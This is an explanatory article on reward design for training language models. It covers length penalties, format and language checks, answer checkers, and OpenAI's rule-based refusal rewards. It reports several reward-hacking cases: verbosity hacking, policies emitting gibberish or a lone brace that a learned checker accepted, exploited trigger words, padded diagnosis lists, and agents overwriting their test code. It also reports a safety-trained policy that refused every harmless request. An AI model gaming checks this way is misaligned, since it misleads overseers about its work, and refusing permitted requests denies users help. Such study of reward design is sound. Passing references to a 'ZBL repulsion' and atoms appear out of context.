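For some tasks, developers have a reference answer and can use its length as the yardstick. Chang and colleagues extracted 351,162 sets of instructions from web pages and used some of them to train models to write the steps toward a stated goal. They compared the length of each response with the length of the reference, using the ratio $r = |\text{gen}|/|\text{ref}|$:

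$$R_{\text{len}}(r) = \begin{cases} 1, & |r-1| \le 0.2 \\[4pt] \exp\left(-5\cdot\dfrac{|r-1|-0.2}{0.8}\right), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response within 20 per cent of the reference length earns a full point. A response earns 0.42 at 1.34 times the reference length, 0.13 at 1.53 times, and 0.15 at half. The reward has two other terms, one point for a correctly numbered list and one point if the judge finds no critical failure. A response 1.53 times the reference length therefore loses 0.87 points, and the extra length makes up for that loss only if it raises the chance of passing the judge by at least 87 percentage points.

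The references average 97 tokens, so the band runs from about 78 to 117. The trained models' responses stayed close to the middle of the band, even though extra words within it are not penalized. This is probably because the models are given only the goal, the materials and the required number of steps, not the reference. They cannot target exactly 1.2 times an unknown length, and if their average were close to the upper edge, many responses would exceed it.

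Chang and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each with and without the length term. The score is the percentage of test responses in which the judge finds no critical failure.

| Model | Length term | Score | Average tokens | Ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 43.52 | 98 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 54.41 | 130 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 48.62 | 97 | 1.00 |
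| Qwen3-8B | no | 67.00 | 149 | 1.53 |

Before reinforcement learning, the two models scored 30.29 and 38.52. Training without the length term more than doubled the gain for the larger model and nearly doubled it for the smaller one. Chang and colleagues still treat the lower scores, from training with the length term, as their main results and call the higher ones verbosity hacking.

### What the extra words were worth

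The case for calling it hacking begins with an early experiment in which Chang and colleagues made instructions wordier while trying not to add information. They found that this could raise the score, though they do not report by how much. They then told every model to write one concise sentence per step and gave it examples. This brought the lengths much closer to those of the references, but the judge still scored the longer responses higher.

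Some preference for longer responses remained. Across responses from seven models, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.015, after adjusting for topic, number of steps and number of materials.

This figure can be used to check whether length alone could explain the higher scores. With the length term, the 4-billion-parameter model passed 43.52 per cent of the time, which is odds of 0.77. Without it, the responses were 33 percentage points longer relative to the reference, which should multiply the odds by $1.015^{33}$, or 1.63, and give a score of about 56. The measured score was 54.41. For the larger model, responses were 53 points longer, which predicts a score of about 68, and the measured score was 67.00. In both cases, the judge's usual preference for longer responses is enough to explain the whole difference.

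The higher score, 67.00, is also suspicious because it would put a model with 8 billion parameters just below OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 67.99 on the same test, and above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 64.26.

Some of the extra words may still have been useful. The figure of 1.015 is a correlation, and a longer response may pass because it gives a temperature or a waiting time that a shorter one leaves out. Chang and colleagues list missing times, quantities and temperatures among the common kinds of failure. Adding "on low for two hours with the lid off" to the recipe for glazed nuts would make it both longer and better. The correlation reflects both useful details like this and padding, in unknown proportions, and so does any prediction based on it.

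A direct test would have people, or at least a different judge, compare the long responses with the short ones. Chang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as outside judges, but only for the models trained with the length term. Most of those models' gains remained under the outside judges. The larger model improved by 10.1 points according to the judge used in training, 8.8 according to GPT-5 and 8.0 according to Gemini. Its responses did not get longer, so length cannot explain the improvement. The smaller model's responses grew from about 90 to 98 tokens, which would account for roughly 3 of its 13 points by the same calculation as before.

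The runs without the length term were preliminary, and no outside judge scored them. There is good evidence that extra length raised their scores, but much weaker evidence that it was worthless. If some of the extra text was useful detail, the length term removed it along with the padding.

The reference length is also a doubtful guide to the length people want. It comes from a web page that a language model condensed into steps. An experienced cook might want fewer than 97 tokens and a beginner might want more. The ZBL repulsion can be wrong by a fifth near its outer edge without doing harm, but a penalty on instructions a third longer than the reference might discourage the detail a reader needs.

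### Separate terms for reasoning and answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Readers can skip the reasoning but not the answer, so it makes sense to measure their lengths separately. Zeng, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent did this in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025). They applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, without first training them to imitate good responses. For open-ended prompts, a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored each answer from −5 to 5. In early experiments, the answers kept getting longer but the reasoning did not.

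Their first term penalises the gap $g$ between the length of the answer and the length of the reasoning. With their settings, it is

$$R_{\text{gap}}(g) = \begin{cases} 0, & g \le 512 \\[4pt] \dfrac{512 - g}{1536}, & 512 < g \le 2048 \\[4pt] -1, & g > 2048 \end{cases}$$

An answer 1,280 tokens longer than the reasoning gets −0.5. The second term depends only on the length of the answer, $l$:

$$R_{\text{answer}}(l) = \begin{cases} 0, & l \le 1024 \\ -0.00025\,l, & 1024 < l \le 4096 \\ -1, & l > 4096 \end{cases}$$

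Zeng and colleagues add the two terms and double the result, so the largest possible penalty is 4 points, while the reward model's scores span 10 points.

The second term of the penalty has a jump, although the penalty is described as smooth. An answer of 1,024 tokens loses nothing, while an answer of 1,025 tokens loses 0.26, or about half a point after doubling. The jump comes at the same length for every prompt, whether the user asks for an essay of 1,100 tokens or asks a yes-or-no question.

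The gap term has a different weakness. Zeng and colleagues wanted reasoning and answers to grow together, but the term only counts tokens, so filler satisfies it as well as reasoning does. A 1,000-token answer with no reasoning gets −0.32, and adding 488 tokens to the reasoning section removes the penalty, whatever those tokens contain.

When the researchers trained on open-ended prompts alone with a length penalty, both the reasoning and the answers lengthened sharply after about 50 steps, without any substantial thinking. They stopped the run at around step 150. When they kept the penalty but mixed in mathematics and science questions with known answers, where padding earns nothing, both parts grew gradually. With the same mixture but no penalty, the answers grew quickly and the reasoning hardly changed. The penalty therefore helped, but only alongside tasks that rewarded real reasoning.

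That last comparison measured length, not whether readers preferred the results. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended responses, compared with 79.6 for Alibaba's instruction-trained version answering without reasoning. But the two models were trained differently throughout, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of the penalty.

Zeng and colleagues also controlled response length without changing the reward. They first capped the whole context at 2,048 tokens, then raised the cap in stages to 24,576. This made training faster and kept responses from growing too quickly early on.

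### Responses that are too short

Reinforcement learning can also make responses too short. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, using a rule-based check for questions with definite answers and a learned reward model for the rest. The reward model tended to give higher scores to wordy explanations, but under the combined reward the responses became shorter during training and were often incomplete.

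They penalised short responses, but only wrong ones. The yardstick is the length of the shortest correct response in the same GRPO group, $\lambda^{\min}$. A wrong response of length $\lambda_i$ gets

$$R^{\lambda}_i = -\,\text{clip}\left(\lambda^{\min} - \lambda_i,\ 0,\ P_{\max}\right)$$

where the clip function keeps the penalty between zero and a maximum of $P_{\max}$. Suppose the correct responses to a question have 180 and 240 tokens. A wrong response of 120 tokens falls short by 60 and receives a penalty, while a wrong response of 200 tokens does not. If every response is correct, or every response is wrong, the term has no effect.

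This rule never penalises a short correct answer. A crude repulsion is harmless when nothing worth keeping lies in the region it penalises, and this rule comes closer to meeting that condition than the other length formulas do. But it works only as well as the developers can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For an open-ended question, a response counts as correct if the reward model's score is above a threshold, so where the penalty applies depends on a learned function and its errors.

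The penalty did stop the responses from shrinking. Its effect on accuracy was mixed:

| Benchmark | Without length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.88 | 44.52 |
| MathVista | 67.40 | 68.00 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.92 | 24.08 |
| MMMU | 48.00 | 47.11 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.08 | 31.56 |
| Average | 43.06 | 43.05 |

Gulhane and Indurthi emphasise the improvement in mathematics, which comes mostly from MathVerse, but the average across all five benchmarks is practically the same. The longer responses were no more accurate overall, though they may have been more complete and easier to follow.

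Studies of other tasks also give little reason to think more reasoning is always better. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips. The model did better when it gave only the emotion words, without reasoning. They suggest the examples used to teach the reasoning were too noisy. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, asked 15 general and medical models to reason step by step through medical questions. Nearly all wrote more, and the extra length was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

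### Lists that keep growing

A reward can favour length when a task asks for a list. Lian and colleagues let their model use any emotion words and scored them by meaning. The scoring treated synonyms as the same emotion, so adding one did not lower the reward, and every extra word was another chance to match the human labels. After reinforcement learning, the model produced long, repetitive lists.

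To stop this, they multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks when the model gives more words than the human label. If the label has $m$ words and the model gives $n$, with $n > m$, the three versions they tried are

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

The factors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61 for a label of three words and a list of six. All three versions stopped the overlong lists. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with the mildest version, 67.79 with the middle one and 67.60 with the strictest, which also made the reward deteriorate during training. The open-vocabulary test set has only 532 clips, so differences this small may be noise. If they are real, the lost points may have come from surplus words that matched by luck. Shorter lists are also quicker to generate and easier to read, which seems worth losing a fraction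 of a point.

However, the mildest formula works badly when the label has only one word, because $\log m$ is then zero and any longer list loses its entire reward. With $P_1$ or $P_2$, a two-word list would keep half its reward.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues found a more extreme case in medicine. Because doctors usually consider several possibilities, the researchers trained models to give a ranked list of answers. Their simplest reward gives full marks if the correct answer appears anywhere in the list, so adding a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If each guess had an independent 5 per cent chance of being right, a list of 10 would succeed 40 per cent of the time and a list of 50 would succeed 92 per cent.

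Another version gives a reward of $1/k$ when the first correct answer is in position $k$. This discourages wrong guesses ahead of the right one but does not penalize guesses after it. Four of the models trained with these rewards ended up producing lists that averaged more than 700 items.

The reward was probably not the only cause. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspect that the models also fell into repetition and became less likely to generate the token that ends a response. A model already trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions did not produce such lists, so the order of training also seems to matter.

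### Repairing the score instead

Developers can also try to remove the preference for length from the learned part of the reward, for example by training the reward model on more pairs in which the longer response is worse, so that length no longer predicts the annotators' choice. An advantage over a length penalty is that developers do not have to decide in advance how long a response should be.

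A comparison by Taveekitworachai and colleagues shows how much a better scorer can do. The first version of their ranked reward required the exact wording of the reference answer. A correct diagnosis under another name earned nothing, which gave the model a reason to list several names for the same condition. In the second version, a judge model decided whether an item meant the same as the reference. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each version and used no length penalty in either.

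| How the reward recognises a correct answer | Average items in list | Lists with a correct answer | Average of $1/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact wording | 17.0 | 61.6% | 44.9% |
| judge model | 4.5 | 60.9% | 48.7% |

Using the judge shortened the lists by a dozen items, about three-quarters of their length, but lowered the share containing a correct answer by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favours the second model, because the test also used a judge model to recognise correct answers. When the researchers required the exact wording, only 14.9 per cent of the second model's lists contained a correct answer, compared with 21.0 per cent of the other model's. For a doctor reading the list, though, the meaning of a diagnosis matters more than its exact wording.

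A judge can also introduce new weaknesses. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, the average of $1/k$ fell from 48.7 to 26.2 per cent. The model had learned to write vague answers or to group several answers into one item, and the judge accepted these during training. A penalty on the number of items would not have caught the grouped answers, because each group counts as one item. Counting is exact, but developers still have to choose what to count, and a policy can move its surplus words into parts of the output that the program does not count.

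## Programs that check format, language and answers

Reasoning models learn mainly from programs that check a response's content as well as its length, for example whether it has the required parts, stays in one language or gives the right final answer. Code can test structure almost perfectly. It usually needs some help from a trained classifier to identify the language, and it needs a reference answer, which may be wrong, to check the solution.

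### Finding the parts of a response

A *format check* mostly exists so that other code can find the answer. In *Magistral*, a response must begin with a tag that opens the reasoning and contain exactly one opening and one closing tag. After the closing tag, a mathematical response must put its final answer in LaTeX's "boxed" command, and a programming response must have at least one code block labelled with its programming language. A program can test all this by searching for fixed strings and counting them. Only a response that passes every test gets the format reward of 0.1 and goes on to the answer checker, which can add 0.9.

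*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check at DeepSeek. The company adds a format reward and an accuracy reward with equal weight. If each reward ranges from 0 to 1, a wrong answer inside the right tags gets half the maximum, compared with a tenth in Mistral's scheme.

This difference has limited importance because GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group. Once every response to a prompt has the right format, the format reward cancels out, whatever its size. It only affects groups in which some responses still break the rule. Similarly, the ZBL repulsion has no effect on a simulation in which all the atoms stay far enough apart.

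Under strict parsing, a correct answer outside the required box gets no more reward than gibberish. Developers accept this because looser extraction makes the answer check unreliable. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checking programs, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that changing only the method of extracting answers can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

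A format check does not test the content of a response. A response with an empty reasoning section and the number 7 in the box would pass. Guo and colleagues limited their format check to structure because they wanted to see how reasoning would develop if they did not steer its content. Their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to solve hard problems. However, its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single response, and such responses could still pass the format check.

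### Keeping to one language

Mistral's model had the same problem in early experiments, often mixing English, Chinese and Russian words. The text made sense, but users would not have liked it.

They translated 10 per cent of their English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. For each response, a program removes formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then passes each to fastText, a small trained classifier that identifies a text's language. If all three labels match, the response earns an extra 0.1. These two changes were enough to make the model follow the user's language closely, and it could also reason in languages outside the translated set.

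The reward is therefore only partly programmatic. Ordinary code removes the formulas and compares the three labels, but a classifier fitted to data produces those labels. The classifier can be wrong, and because it gives one label to a whole text, a few foreign words would probably pass. Still, telling French from Russian is much easier than judging whether an answer is helpful, and only 0.1 of the reward depends on the classifier.

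Guo and colleagues used a graded version in training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It measures the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The graded reward gives the policy credit for each improvement, whereas Mistral's is all or nothing. But the policy can increase the share of English words without removing any foreign ones. Reasoning with 50 Chinese words and 500 English ones scores 0.91, and adding another 500 English words raises the score to 0.95.

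The two rewards also cover different parts of the response. If a user asks in English for a French translation, the answer should be in French, but Mistral's rule would then withhold the 0.1. This hardly matters for Mistral, because its training problems are all mathematics and programming. Guo and colleagues apply their reward to other kinds of prompt too, but it checks only the reasoning, so the answer can be in any language.

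The language reward made DeepSeek's model slightly worse at its tasks, but Guo and colleagues kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. *Magistral* reports no such loss. The loss at DeepSeek may mean the reward excluded some reasoning that would have reached the right answer.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

An *answer checker* for mathematics extracts the final answer, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the reference. Mistral's checker takes the answer from the last box in the response and processes it with several parsers and SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. It can therefore match $x(x+1)$ with $x^2+x$, which a string comparison would miss.

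For programming problems, the reference is a set of tests. Mistral's checker takes the first code block in the answer, compiles it if it is in C++, and runs it on 20 tests chosen at random from the set. Each test has a limit of 4 seconds and 300 megabytes of memory. The program earns the 0.9 only if it passes all 20. Every response in a GRPO group is run on the same 20 tests, because otherwise a response could score higher than the others just because its tests were easier.

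Checkers like these work on a limited range of problems, so developers choose suitable problems before training. Mistral started with about 699,000 mathematical problems. It removed proofs, multi-part questions and incomplete problems, and reworded multiple-choice questions so that they no longer offered options. That left 501,000 problems, from which Mistral selected 38,000 by difficulty.

The reference answer can also be wrong. Mistral's developers had a trained model attempt each problem 16 times and removed the problem if most attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. This catches many errors in the data, but it also removes problems on which the model makes the same mistake every time and from which it could have learned. For code, they discarded tests on which known solutions disagreed. If the solutions agreed but none passed the test, the developers replaced the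 expected output with the solutions' most common output.

### Why DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of reasoning

Guo and colleagues did not use a learned reward model on reasoning tasks because they had observed that policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. They add that retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole training process.

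DeepSeek could train R1-Zero for a long time using only rule-based rewards. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

They still needed reward models for general requests, because they had no reliable rule for judging things like writing. To build one for helpfulness, they had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, to avoid a length bias. They trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

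Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, the model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent. The Arena-Hard gain probably overstates the improvement somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the test closely resembles the reward used in training.

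### A reward written for a single problem

An exact-match reward gives no help to a policy that never reaches the right answer. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied this with one problem from the 2025 AIME. It asks how many pairs of integers $(x,y)$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$, so one of the two brackets must be zero. If $4x=3y$, the solutions are $x=3k$, $y=4k$ with $k$ from −25 to 25, which gives 51 pairs. If $3x=-2y$, they are $x=2k$, $y=-3k$ with $k$ from −33 to 33, which gives 67. The total is 118, but this counts $(0,0)$ twice, so the answer is 117.

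Clay and colleagues knew that 118 was the likely mistake and wrote it into the reward. A response with 117 in the box gets 1.0 and one with 118 gets 0.6. For any other answer, a judge model with 32 billion parameters looks for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A response that does not end with a boxed answer loses 0.5, one that goes round in circles without reaching 117 loses 0.3, and the total cannot fall below zero. Leaving out the penalty for circling, the formula gives these rewards:

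| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| 117 in the box, whatever the reasoning | 1.0 |
| 118 in the box, whatever the reasoning | 0.6 |
| another number in the box, all five steps correct | 0.6 |
| 117 without a box, all five steps correct | 0.1 |
| 118 without a box, the first four steps correct | 0 |

A complete and correct solution without a box therefore scores a sixth as much as a wrong answer in a box, though a person marking the paper would score the correct solution higher. An answer of 118, which misses only the last step, also scores more than the 0.35 given in total for the first four steps.

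A model with 7 billion parameters found the answer to this problem in 3.9 per cent of attempts before training, 10.2 per cent after training with exact match only and 92.2 per cent after training with the detailed reward. Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem, so the experiment shows that partial credit can lead a policy to an answer it rarely finds, but not whether the training helps on other problems.

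Clay and colleagues also used the detailed reward to train a copy of the model that they had first trained to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, although it never answered 117. They take this as a sign that it had relearned the intermediate steps. However, answering 118 also earns a fixed reward of 0.6, so the average alone doesn't show whether the model had relearned the steps or was answering 118.

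Giving partial credit for a nearly correct answer requires knowing the mistake in advance. Clay and colleagues could anticipate the mistake for one problem, but nobody can do that by hand for all 38,000 of Mistral's problems.

### Correct answers that a checker rejects

An answer checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, usually because the correct one is in an unexpected form. Researchers measure the first error with *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the second with *recall*, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

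Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the precision and recall of three widely used rule-based checkers. They collected responses to problems from four mathematical training sets and used GPT-4o to decide which were correct. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators. All three checkers had a precision above 99 per cent, but their average recall was only 86 per cent. They typically failed when matching a correct answer to the reference depended on context or units. For example, $0.5\pi$ and 90° are the same angle in a geometry problem, and "3 hours" is the same as "180 minutes", but a rule-based checker treats them as equivalent only if someone has written a rule that covers them.

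Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested answer checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Any rejection is therefore certain to be an error, and no human or model judge is needed. Across 307,420 verdicts, four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one software library gave different verdicts about half the time. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the default LaTeX configuration's failures on answers it should have handled.

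| Study | Answers tested | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | four mathematical datasets, average | 14% |
| Huang and colleagues | the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1 | 22% |
| Huang and colleagues | general science, one checker | 53% |
| Xin | rewritten reference answers, best checker | 4.8% |
| Xin | rewritten reference answers, worst checker | 46.2% |

Xin's figures show that the choice of checker, and even its settings, can matter more than the difficulty of the mathematics. They are not error rates for training, because her program selects notation differently from a policy.

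*TinyV* (2025) traces most wrong rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference. According to Gupta and Joshi, its audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5 per cent were correct. This often-quoted figure is a share of the rejections, not of the correct answers. Suppose a policy gets 500 of 1,000 problems right and the checker has a recall of 86 per cent. The checker rejects 70 correct answers and about 500 wrong ones, so about 12 per cent of its rejections are mistakes. As the policy improves, there are fewer wrong answers to reject, and this share rises even if the checker's recall stays the same.

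Recall also gets worse as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that the checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because these models solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. A checker that worked well for an earlier model may therefore hold back a stronger one.

### What wrong rejections cost

A crude fixed term is harmless only if it penalises nothing worth keeping. A checker with a recall of 86 per cent does not meet that condition, because it rejects 14 per cent of correct answers. Training can still tolerate these errors because the policy attempts each problem several times.

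Let $\rho^-$ be the chance that the checker rejects a correct answer and $\rho^+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The policy learns from the difference,

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. One that rejects 14 per cent of correct answers and accepts almost no wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.86, so the signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report figures from a comparison on 500 MATH problems in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.50.

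The formula assumes that errors are random, but actual rejections depend on the answer's notation, which can be better or worse for training than random errors. If half the responses in a group write the answer in a form that the checker accepts, the update favours that form and training largely corrects the error. If all of them use a rejected form, none receives a reward and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that rejections cluster within groups, although this may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems.

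To measure how much mistaken rejections by the rules harm training, Huang and colleagues had a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recheck every answer the rules rejected. Policies trained with the rules alone averaged 55.0 per cent on six mathematical benchmarks, and those trained with the second check averaged 57.3 per cent. The second check made training about a quarter longer. The gain is modest, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run. The gap was wider in general science, at 3.6 points, where the rules reject more answers.

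### Wrong answers that a checker accepts

Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce them. Huang and colleagues saw this when they tried to improve the small model that gave the second check. Further training on labelled examples raised its recall on the difficult cases from 49 to 62 per cent and its precision from 68 to 73 per cent. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning with the retrained checker, the training reward rose sharply while the true quality of the responses fell. The policy had learned to produce a lone opening brace or a long run of gibberish, both of which the checker accepted.

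This checker was vulnerable to misleading text partly because it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Another model, xVerify, gives its verdict directly. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training.

The overall error rate predicts this danger poorly, because an error matters most when the policy can find it by chance and then repeat it at will. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on simple arithmetic tasks with errors planted in the checker. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the results, a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" brought accuracy down from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When the checker instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because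 using it earned too little reward.

Programs without any learned part also have such errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin found a checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, probably because of a tolerance meant for rounding errors. The same checker would correctly reject 118 when the answer is 117. Gupta and Joshi also describe a logic benchmark in which the policy was supposed to find a general rule. The program checked the labels of the examples without error, but it didn't check whether there was a rule. One trained model just listed the labels on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks.

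Unit tests are especially prone to accepting incorrect programs because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour. An automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Adding more tests helps, but tests written by a language model can reject correct repairs, as 61.9 per cent did in the same study.

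Weak tests do not always harm the policy. In another experiment in the survey, tests that passed some wrong programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate problems was practically unchanged. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently learned no simple way to produce them reliably.

Some agents have overwritten the code meant to test their work, whereas simulated atoms cannot alter the repulsion formula.

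The evidence on how much reward error a model can tolerate during training is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. One Qwen model reached 72.0 per cent on MATH problems when the checker reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed. Some Qwen models improve on these benchmarks even with random rewards, possibly because they saw the problems during pretraining. Developers therefore cannot assume that other models will tolerate as much error.

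### A zero on easy arithmetic

In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a failure involving both format and answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, and compared several sources of reward. Their test sets included GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH. They instructed the model to put four hash signs before its final answer on GSM8K and to put its final answer in a box on MATH.

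RLAR is their own system. In it, a language model chooses a reward function for each prompt, either by finding a suitable reward model online or by writing a checking program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Source of reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| SkyLlama, learned reward model | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| SkyQwen, learned reward model | 0.0 | 67.0 |
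| SeedX, learned reward model | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 92.0 | 56.2 |
| rules chosen by people | 95.3 | 53.8 |
| RLAR | 93.7 | 59.8 |

All three policies trained on the learned reward models scored zero on the easier test while improving on the harder one. Feng and colleagues read the responses and found that these policies put every answer in a box on both tests.

The zero clearly understates the model's arithmetic ability. A model that solves 72.6 per cent of MATH can do school word problems, but the checker looked for its answers in the wrong place and rejected them. Much of the improvement elsewhere in the table may also come from changes in how the answers were presented. The researchers chose SeedX for its multilingual ability, so it is unlikely to have taught the policy much mathematics. It is more likely that Qwen3-8B could already solve many of these problems and that training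 changed whether it gave answers in a form the checker could read.

However, the policy also failed to follow an explicit instruction, and in that respect the checker worked as intended. If another program had needed the hash signs, it would have received nothing, and the user would have been right to call the response a failure.

The cause lies mainly in the reward. Feng and colleagues call the behaviour format hacking, but they do not report that a box earned a higher score than the hash signs. The reward models may have scored both formats equally. If so, training on MATH made boxes more common and nothing in the reward preserved the hash signs. The rules people chose included a check of the final number, so a policy that dropped the required marker would have lost its reward.

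A capable judge can also remedy this without a hand-written check. The policy trained with GPT-5 as judge reached 92.0 per cent, presumably because GPT-5 can detect when a response ignores its instructions. But a search for four hash signs takes almost no compute and cannot miss them. Scoring the answer and the format separately would also have helped, with one program that accepts the right number in either format and another that checks only the marker. The results would then have shown a policy that could do the arithmetic but had stopped following the instruction.

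## Written rules that a judge model applies

The term "rule-based reward" has two meanings. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek use it for code, such as an answer checker or a format check. OpenAI has used it for a sentence, such as "the response contains a short apology", that a judge model applies. Developers can keep the wording of such a *written rule* fixed throughout training, but the judge is learned and can fail on unfamiliar text, just as a reward model can. The ZBL repulsion has a fixed formula and needs no learned judge, because a program finds close pairs of atoms by measuring the distance between them.

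### OpenAI's rules for refusals

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. Human comparisons had caused two problems. Some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. And the first policy trained on the human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The training data of a learned potential has the same kind of gap where atoms overlap.

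Mu and colleagues used 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions. One is that the response apologises briefly, another that it says it cannot comply, and a third that it criticises the user. Whether a proposition counts for or against a response depends on the request. For example, the response must say it cannot comply when someone asks for malware, but is marked down for saying so when someone asks how to steal a base in baseball.

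A grader, which is itself a language model, estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true of response $c$ to prompt $p$. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Some of the $\phi_i$ are probabilities of broader classes, such as "ideal" or "disallowed", that combine several propositions. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights $w_i$ instead of choosing them. They had a model write four responses of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts, then adjusted the weights until, as far as possible, each better response led each worse one by at least 1 point. With only about 20 weights for each type of request, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. So people wrote the rules and the ranking, and a small fit did the rest.

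The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4, on responses they had labelled by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Proposition | Smallest | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains a short apology | 38 | 61 | 67 | 91 |
| says it cannot comply | 6 | 94 | 29 | 98 |
| adds content beyond a brief refusal | 92 | 8 | 10 | 89 |
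| average of all 21 | 44 | 68 | 75 | 94 |

The propositions were worded the same way for every grader size. Accuracy on a single proposition could even fall sharply with a larger grader, as it did for the statement of inability. The graders' errors affected the policies trained with them. Training with a small grader mostly rewarded refusing, and policies refused fewer harmless requests as grader size increased.

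With the largest grader, the method worked well. In the main comparison, members of the team labelled responses without knowing which policy had written them:

| Safety training | Safe responses | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

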